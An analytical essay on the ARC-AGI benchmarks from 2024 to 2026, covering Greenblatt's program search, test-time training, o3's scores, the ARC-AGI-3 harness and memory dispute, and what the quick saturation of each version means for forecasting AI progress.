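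Greenblatt's method solved 50 percent of a sample of 100 public evaluation tasks with three guesses each, and 48 percent with two. Each doubling of the number of programs added about three percentage points. Repairing programs raised the score from 37 to 50 percent. Without repairs, the same gain would have required about 100,000 programs per puzzle. Greenblatt estimated that reaching 70 percent would take about two million programs per puzzle. He qualified his claim to a record after readers pointed out that an earlier system had done about as well on the public tasks. When ARC Prize ran his method on the semi-private set, it scored 43 percent, compared with 5 percent for GPT-4o answering directly. The semi-private tasks were not online, so his result probably did not depend on the model having seen the answers.

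Greenblatt used this against Chollet's claim that language models learn nothing while they work on a task. He argued that picking the best of a few thousand random Python programs would fail, so the model must already have been writing programs close to the right one, which required learning something from the three examples. Chollet replied that a language model combined with a code interpreter is the kind of hybrid he had recommended, in which a neural network guides a search through programs. Greenblatt answered that if adding an interpreter is enough to make a system a hybrid, then the claim that AI needs hybrids has little content. One reader proposed a cleaner test of the claim, which would be refuted if a model given the puzzles as prompts returned finished grids without using code.

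Both men can cite this result. The method was a simple version of Chollet's remedy, and it raised the same model's score from 5 to 43 percent. But Greenblatt built it in six days, which suggests that the search was not the hard part.

Greenblatt also thought the dispute mattered for policy. Knoop opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to test them for dangerous capabilities. Greenblatt thought Knoop opposed it because he believed language models would not scale, and replied that anyone who opposes safety rules for that reason had better be right. The governor vetoed the bill, and in December Knoop, writing for ARC Prize (2024), approved of the veto, arguing that AGI still needed new ideas.

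### The 2024 competition and test-time training

The prize competition ran until 10 November and drew 1,430 teams. The best score on the private tasks had risen only from 20 percent in 2020 to 33 percent in 2023, but it reached 55.5 percent during the five-month competition. MindsAI, whose member Jack Cole had come up repeatedly in the interview, achieved that score. The ARChitects won first prize with 53.5 percent and published their method.

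Both teams used test-time training. A language model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, normally stay fixed after release. Test-time training briefly adjusts them for each new puzzle before the model answers. Three example pairs are too few for this, so Akyürek and colleagues make more practice problems from them. They hide the output of one pair and have the model predict it from the other two, repeating this for each pair. They also flip, rotate and recolour the grids, which preserves the logic of the rule, to produce up to 250 practice problems. They then train a small set of extra weights for a few steps, for that puzzle alone. The system answers several transformed versions of the test grid, reverses the transformations on its answers, and chooses among them by vote.

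Akyürek and colleagues found that test-time training raised the accuracy of a model with one billion parameters from 5 to 29 percent. A model with eight billion reached 53 percent on the public evaluation tasks, or 61.9 percent when they combined it with a program-writing system. Chollet and colleagues took such results as confirmation that models need to adapt, and reported that no system predicting grids with frozen weights had scored above 11 percent. That limit seems to depend on the tasks, because Akyürek and colleagues got 36 percent from their largest model on 80 public tasks with ordinary fine-tuning alone. Larger models also did better before test-time training, as Patel would have expected, but afterwards the models with one and three billion parameters were about equal.

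Test-time training fits Chollet's account of what language models lacked better than it fits his conditions for a fair test. The successful teams first trained their models on large collections of ARC-like puzzles, one containing 400,000. In the interview, Chollet had objected to Cole's earlier system for this reason, though he praised its adaptation. His own remedy had not yet taken the lead. Programs that searched with the help of a language model scored in the 40s, as did brute-force search with no neural network.

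More computing power made surprisingly little difference. Entrants on the separate leaderboard for commercial models could spend about a thousand times as much, and the top scorer, Jeremy Berman, reached 53.6 percent. He explains in *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5* that Greenblatt's post prompted his attempt. Chollet and colleagues estimated that a method like Greenblatt's would need about 100 million programs per puzzle to reach 85 percent, and they called the fact that ARC remained unsolved "strong evidence that the solution does not yet exist". They were referring to public methods, and OpenAI presented a private method two weeks later.

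### OpenAI's o3

On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced o3, the successor to o1, a model it had previewed in September. Both models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. OpenAI had ARC Prize test o3 at two levels of computing, and the results are in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024):

| Setting | Attempts sampled per task | Score, semi-private tasks | Cost per task | Cost of all 100 tasks |
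|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low compute | 6 | 75.7% | $26 | $2,680 |
| High compute | 1,024 | 87.5% | $4,560 | $456,000 |

ARC Prize revised these cost estimates upward in December 2025, using the price of a related product. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, gives the original low-compute figure as $6,677 for 400 public tasks, or about $17 each. ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 per task. The high-compute setting used 172 times as much compute and scored 12 points higher, a gain of about 1.6 points per doubling of compute.

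OpenAI disclosed that it had trained o3 on 75 percent of the public training tasks, or about 300 puzzles, and gave no further details. This is probably within Chollet's rules, since those tasks exist to teach the basic concepts. But the earlier models on the leaderboard had been tested without extra training on ARC, and nobody measured how much that training helped o3. The version OpenAI released in April 2025 had no direct training on ARC and scored 41 percent on its low setting and 53 percent on its medium one, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025). These scores don't isolate the effect of the training, because the released model also differed in other ways and used less computing power.

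Chollet called o3 a genuine breakthrough in adapting to new tasks, but he did not think it was AGI because it still failed some very easy puzzles. He also noted that a large ensemble of competition entries that used little compute could by then solve 81 percent of the private tasks, so ARC-AGI-1 was reaching the end of its usefulness. In January 2025, in a post that Willison reproduces, he wrote that passing the test meant a system had "non-zero fluid intelligence" but gave little indication of how much.

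### A new idea or an extension of the old one

Chollet thought the result vindicated him. Four years of scaling had taken OpenAI's models from zero to 5 percent, and he wrote, "You couldn't throw more compute at GPT-4 and get these results." He thought that o3 searched through possible chains of reasoning, with the language model guiding the search, and that each chain served as a program written in ordinary language. If so, two of his claims from June still hold: that training a larger model on more text was not enough, and that the missing ability was adapting to the task at hand. The evidence for both is good, and ARC Prize also judged that scaling up earlier models could not easily explain the released o3's performance.

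Chollet's explanation of how o3 works is weaker. He admitted that he was speculating, and that o3 differed from what he had recommended because it never ran its "programs" to check them against the examples. It took puzzles as text and returned grids, much as Greenblatt's reader had proposed in June. Chollet could call this program synthesis only by counting a chain of reasoning as a program. If he had used the word "program" so broadly in June, he would have had less reason to say that language models needed a different kind of system around them.

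Those who had argued for scaling could reply that OpenAI succeeded quickly by extending its language models. It previewed o1 three months after the interview and announced o3 three months after that. Patel's friends had predicted roughly this kind of addition within a couple of years. On this reading, they were right that the remaining work was straightforward for a company that already had a strong language model. Chollet was wrong to call that work the very hard part, and wrong to say in the interview that language models were an "off-ramp" on the path to AGI. His doubt that language models would reach 80 percent within a year also looks wrong, unless one excludes o3 from that category or counts only its low-compute score.

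The results also weaken a suggestion from Patel, on the scaling side, that models trained on images as well as text might be much better at ARC. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 were trained on both but scored about 5 percent when prompted directly. Difficulty reading the grids may have held GPT-4o back, as Greenblatt thought, but the version of o3 that ARC Prize tested in December did well working only with text.

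The two readings therefore agree more than the argument in June would suggest. In both, pretraining alone had not solved ARC, but a language model with something added had. Chollet correctly identified what was missing but misjudged how long it would take to supply. Neither reading settles whether scaling had added to intelligence in his sense. He had said it added none, but also that larger models have more building blocks to recombine, and o3's search needed such blocks. Separating the contributions of scale and search would require running the same search on a smaller model, and OpenAI published no such comparison with the ARC results.

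## What the results of 2025 and 2026 mean for forecasting

After o3, ARC Prize released two harder versions of the test, and AI systems reached high scores on each much sooner than they had on the first. On ARC-AGI-2, the best competition score rose from 24 to 91 percent in thirteen months. On ARC-AGI-3, the best score for a commercial model rose from under 1 percent to 99.9 percent in a little over five months. Almost nothing in the early scores suggested that either rise was coming. The scores also come from different task sets and harnesses, and from runs with very different costs, so a forecaster has to separate them by these conditions before drawing a trend.

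### Refinement loops and ARC-AGI-2

ARC Prize announced ARC-AGI-2 on 24 March 2025. NVARC, a team from the chipmaker Nvidia, won that year's competition, solving 24.03 percent of the private tasks at about $0.20 per task. Commercial models scored higher but cost more. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 31 percent at $0.81 per task, and 54 percent at $31 per task with a harness from the company Poetiq.

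Chollet and colleagues describe the year's main method as a refinement loop. A system proposes a solution, gets feedback on it, revises it and repeats. Grid puzzles suit this method because the example pairs supply the feedback. Greenblatt's program repairs in 2024 were an early case. Test-time training is also a refinement loop, but it revises the model's weights instead of a written program.

Two tiny networks solved some ARC puzzles using such loops without a large language model. The Tiny Recursive Model, with 7 million parameters, starts from a guess and improves it in up to 16 steps. It solved 45 percent of ARC-AGI-1 test tasks and 8 percent of ARC-AGI-2 tasks. CompressARC has only 76,000 parameters, which start at random values, and it trains only on the puzzle it is solving. It solved 20 percent of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks and 4 percent of ARC-AGI-2, taking about 20 minutes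 per puzzle on one consumer graphics card. CompressARC's scores are low, but they can't come from puzzles it had seen before.

Large models may score higher on ARC partly because they have trained on similar puzzles. In January 2026 Chollet and colleagues concluded that ARC data were well represented in frontier models, citing Gemini's unprompted use of ARC's colour codes. They could not tell how much this raised scores, or whether any company had intended it. Knowing the codes shows only that a model has seen the public puzzles, but enough practice on those makes similar hidden puzzles less novel. The P-ARC results fit this explanation, since every model did much worse on the newly written tasks than on the old public ones, though the new tasks may have been harder. This does not matter for forecasting scores on grid puzzles, but it makes those scores weaker evidence of how models will handle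 unfamiliar work.

The 2026 competition had stricter conditions than commercial testing, because entries run offline on limited hardware. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in the results of 4 December, Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, solved 91.25 percent of the private tasks, and three other teams passed 85 percent. *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Chen received the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* lists a computing budget for competition entries of $50 for 120 tasks, or about 42 cents per task. A year earlier, Poetiq's harness had reached 54 percent at $31 per task.

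Much simpler systems also made progress. A model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69 percent on the competition's public leaderboard. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes AlexNot, a program without any neural network that solved 13.33 percent of the public evaluation tasks at $0.000035 per task. The third-placed entry of 2025 scored about the same, but on the private tasks.

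### ARC-AGI-3 and the dispute over memory

ARC Prize tests commercial models on the semi-private games. Its standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface. From September 2026, ARC Prize also reported scores with a "provider adapter", which uses the memory features that a model's developer built for it.

| Date | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
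| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

With the adapter and its highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. The score does not account for cost, which was $18,817 for 55 games in the 99.9 percent run, or about $342 per game. ARC Prize had paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

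The dispute over harnesses began in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traced much of GPT-5.6 Sol's trouble to two features of the official harness. After every action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, leaving only past moves and brief notes. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. One 64-by-64 grid takes at least 4,096 characters, so the model could see at most about 40 grids.

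OpenAI changed both settings, keeping the reasoning and replacing the cut-off with compaction, in which the system summarises a long history. On the public games, which are easier than the semi-private ones, Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model wrote a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimated from game logs that the average human tester had scored 48 percent. The same model in the same month therefore scored either far below the average tester or fairly close, depending on these settings.

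ARC Prize had good reason to want a standard setup. Researchers at Duke University had built the harness that helped Claude Opus 4.6 on one game but not on another. They developed it on three public games, so it contained some of their own solution. In July, Zeng, Wang and colleagues went further in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Their harness makes a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against past moves, and plan with it. Their 99 percent comes from the public games, and they used a second model to rerun any game that scored below 80, keeping the better result.

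OpenAI's settings contained nothing about the games. Chollet accepted this distinction in a reply quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but allowed general settings available to every customer, provided that testers report the settings and the cost, so Astra's score of 99.9 percent counts under his rule.

Whether memory should count as part of the model or part of the test depends on the comparison. Human testers remembered their reasoning from earlier moves, so a comparison with people should let the model keep its reasoning too. The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, and it tests whether a model can decide what to write down. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to cope with those conditions. Claude Fable 5.2's score of 81.2 percent suggests that a model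 can make up for much of the missing memory by taking good notes.

*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) gives the harness too much credit. OpenAI's best score on the standard harness rose from 7.8 to 62.7 percent between July and September, a larger gain than the 37 points that the adapter added for Astra. Better memory alone had raised Sol's score only to 38.3 percent, on easier games.

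The adapter raised Astra's score from 35.2 to 96.7 percent even with Astra's reasoning set to "none". If that setting leaves no hidden reasoning to preserve, most of the gain must come from how the adapter handles a long history.

### What low scores predicted

ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years, from 2019 until o3 scored 87.5 percent in December 2024. ARC-AGI-2 lasted one year or 20 months, depending on the conditions. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* described it as effectively saturated in March 2026, largely because of software built around the models, but offline competitors didn't pass 85 percent until December. ARC-AGI-3 lasted just over five months with the provider adapter, but scores on the standard harness still had room to improve after eight months.

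Three shrinking intervals are too few to establish a law. Few people worked on ARC-AGI-1 before the prize, whereas 8,466 teams entered the two competitions of 2026 and the leading laboratories now report ARC scores for their new models. Some of the speed-up must come from this extra effort. Still, a low score at release did not mean that a test would last.

After ARC Prize analysed 160 games played by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* attributed the models' scores of below 1 percent to those errors. In July, less than two months before Astra's results came out, The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called Sol's score of 7.8 percent "scandalous" for a model that could refute mathematical conjectures.

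The scoring formula is one reason the rise looked so sudden. Later levels count for more, and a system can reach them only by finishing the earlier ones. Suppose a system plays a six-level game as efficiently as the human baseline, has the same chance of solving each level, and stops at the first one it fails. If that chance is 50 percent, its average score is about 9 percent. The average rises to 25 percent if the chance is 70 percent, 64 percent if it is 90, and 96 percent if it is 99. Someone who saw only the 9 percent score would think the system could do very little, although it could already solve half the levels it reached.

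Scores on ARC-AGI-1, measured as the share of tasks solved, rose only from 0 to 5 percent in the four years before o3, as Chollet notes in a passage that Willison (2024) quotes. A straight line through those two points reaches 85 percent in 2088. That projection failed because OpenAI changed the method, and the old method's scores could not have shown when a new one would arrive. Extrapolating from o3's jump would have been no safer, since almost a year later Gemini 3 Pro solved only 31 percent of ARC-AGI-2 without a special harness.

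Results under looser conditions gave a better warning. Poetiq scored 54 percent on ARC-AGI-2 with an expensive system a year before cheap offline systems passed 85 percent. Before ARC-AGI-3 launched, the Duke harness let a model finish three public games in about as many actions as people took. Zeng and colleagues reached 99 percent on the public games about two months before Astra did so on the semi-private ones. Each result showed that existing models could do the tasks with help, which then had to be made general or cheap. These few cases suggest that forecasters should look at the best result anyone has obtained by any means, as well as the official score.

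METR, a group that evaluates AI models, avoids some of these problems by tracking a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR put the horizon at up to 27 hours on tasks that are largely software work, compared with about an hour in March 2025. Unlike a percentage score, a time horizon has no maximum, so steady growth appears as repeated doublings instead of flattening near 100 percent.

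But task length is only one kind of difficulty. People who completed an ARC-AGI-3 game took a median of eight minutes. The best models scored under 1 percent on these games, a year after models had reached a one-hour horizon on software. In the spring of 2026, a forecaster using METR's trend would have been too optimistic about ARC-AGI-3. Relying on the ARC scores instead would have led to forecasts for the autumn that were too pessimistic.

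### How the organisers' forecasts did

Few people know the benchmark better than its organisers, but their forecasts did badly when they predicted that a gap between AI and people would last. Knoop had expected the original puzzles to remain unbeaten for years, but o3 passed 85 percent in six months. Before launching ARC-AGI-3, the team expected that AI systems would need many more actions than people even when they won. ARC Prize now reports that this is true of brute-force methods, but that a frontier model that has worked out a game's rules generally uses a number of actions within the human range.

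The ARC Prize team judged in January 2026 that improving accuracy on the grid puzzles would mostly take engineering, while improving efficiency would take new ideas. The results in December support the first part. But four teams scored above 85 percent within the competition's small computing budget, so either the new ideas arrived within months or engineering was enough for efficiency too. People are still far more efficient in other ways, such as needing much less practice.

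They did better at predicting where improvements would come from. In April, *ARC-AGI-3* forecast that the most general ideas from outside harnesses would end up inside commercial models, as chain-of-thought reasoning had. By September, Astra was writing its own compact notation for a game's objects and rules, and planning with it. Zeng and colleagues had built a harness in July to make models do something similar. OpenAI may not have taken the idea from anyone, but the change was in the direction the paper had predicted.

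Another claim from January is harder to score because Chollet and colleagues named no result that would count against it. They wrote that machines able to adapt efficiently enough to produce "paradigm-shifting innovation" remained "firmly within the realm of science fiction." By December, as Faisal reports, ARC Prize itself was pointing to OpenAI's proof for the forced Navier–Stokes equations and to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. The organisers say both came from working exhaustively through problems that people had already formalised. One can accept that description and still think the January claim aged badly, but nobody can say for certain that it failed.

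### A real gap or moving goalposts

Chollet wrote in December 2024 that AGI will have arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. On this view, a new version of ARC is a new search for such tasks rather than a change of standard, because beating one version was never the goal. The organisers said when they launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI. They had also shown early versions of its games in July 2025, well before anyone had reached the 85 percent target on ARC-AGI-2. The gap they found was real in one important sense, since models that did well on grids could barely play the games when every company's models were tested under the same conditions.

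The objection is that the designers choose tasks because current models fail them. A low score at launch therefore partly reflects that selection, and is weak evidence of how far AI is from people in general. The memory dispute strengthens the objection, because some of the gap came from the harness. Chollet's criterion is also hard to meet conclusively, since designers who fail to find tasks that are easy for people but hard for AI may just need to search longer.

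I think both points hold, and they suggest using the series differently from an ordinary benchmark. The launch score shows that a weakness exists, but how long the weakness lasts once many people are working on it is a better guide to the pace of progress. By that measure, the weaknesses ARC's designers have found are disappearing faster.

ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal describes its target as the "invention gap", meaning tasks that require new ideas rather than known ones. In September the organisers had said they were exploring how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems. They also acknowledged that ARC-AGI-3's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

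The plan raises a difficulty that the earlier versions did not have. A machine's failure on the grids and games was informative because ordinary people could solve them within minutes, but most people rarely invent anything that others would call new. The designers may find small acts of invention that untrained testers can manage in a session. The results of that human testing will matter as much as the first AI scores, because if most testers also fail, a model's low score will not show that it lacks something ordinary people have.
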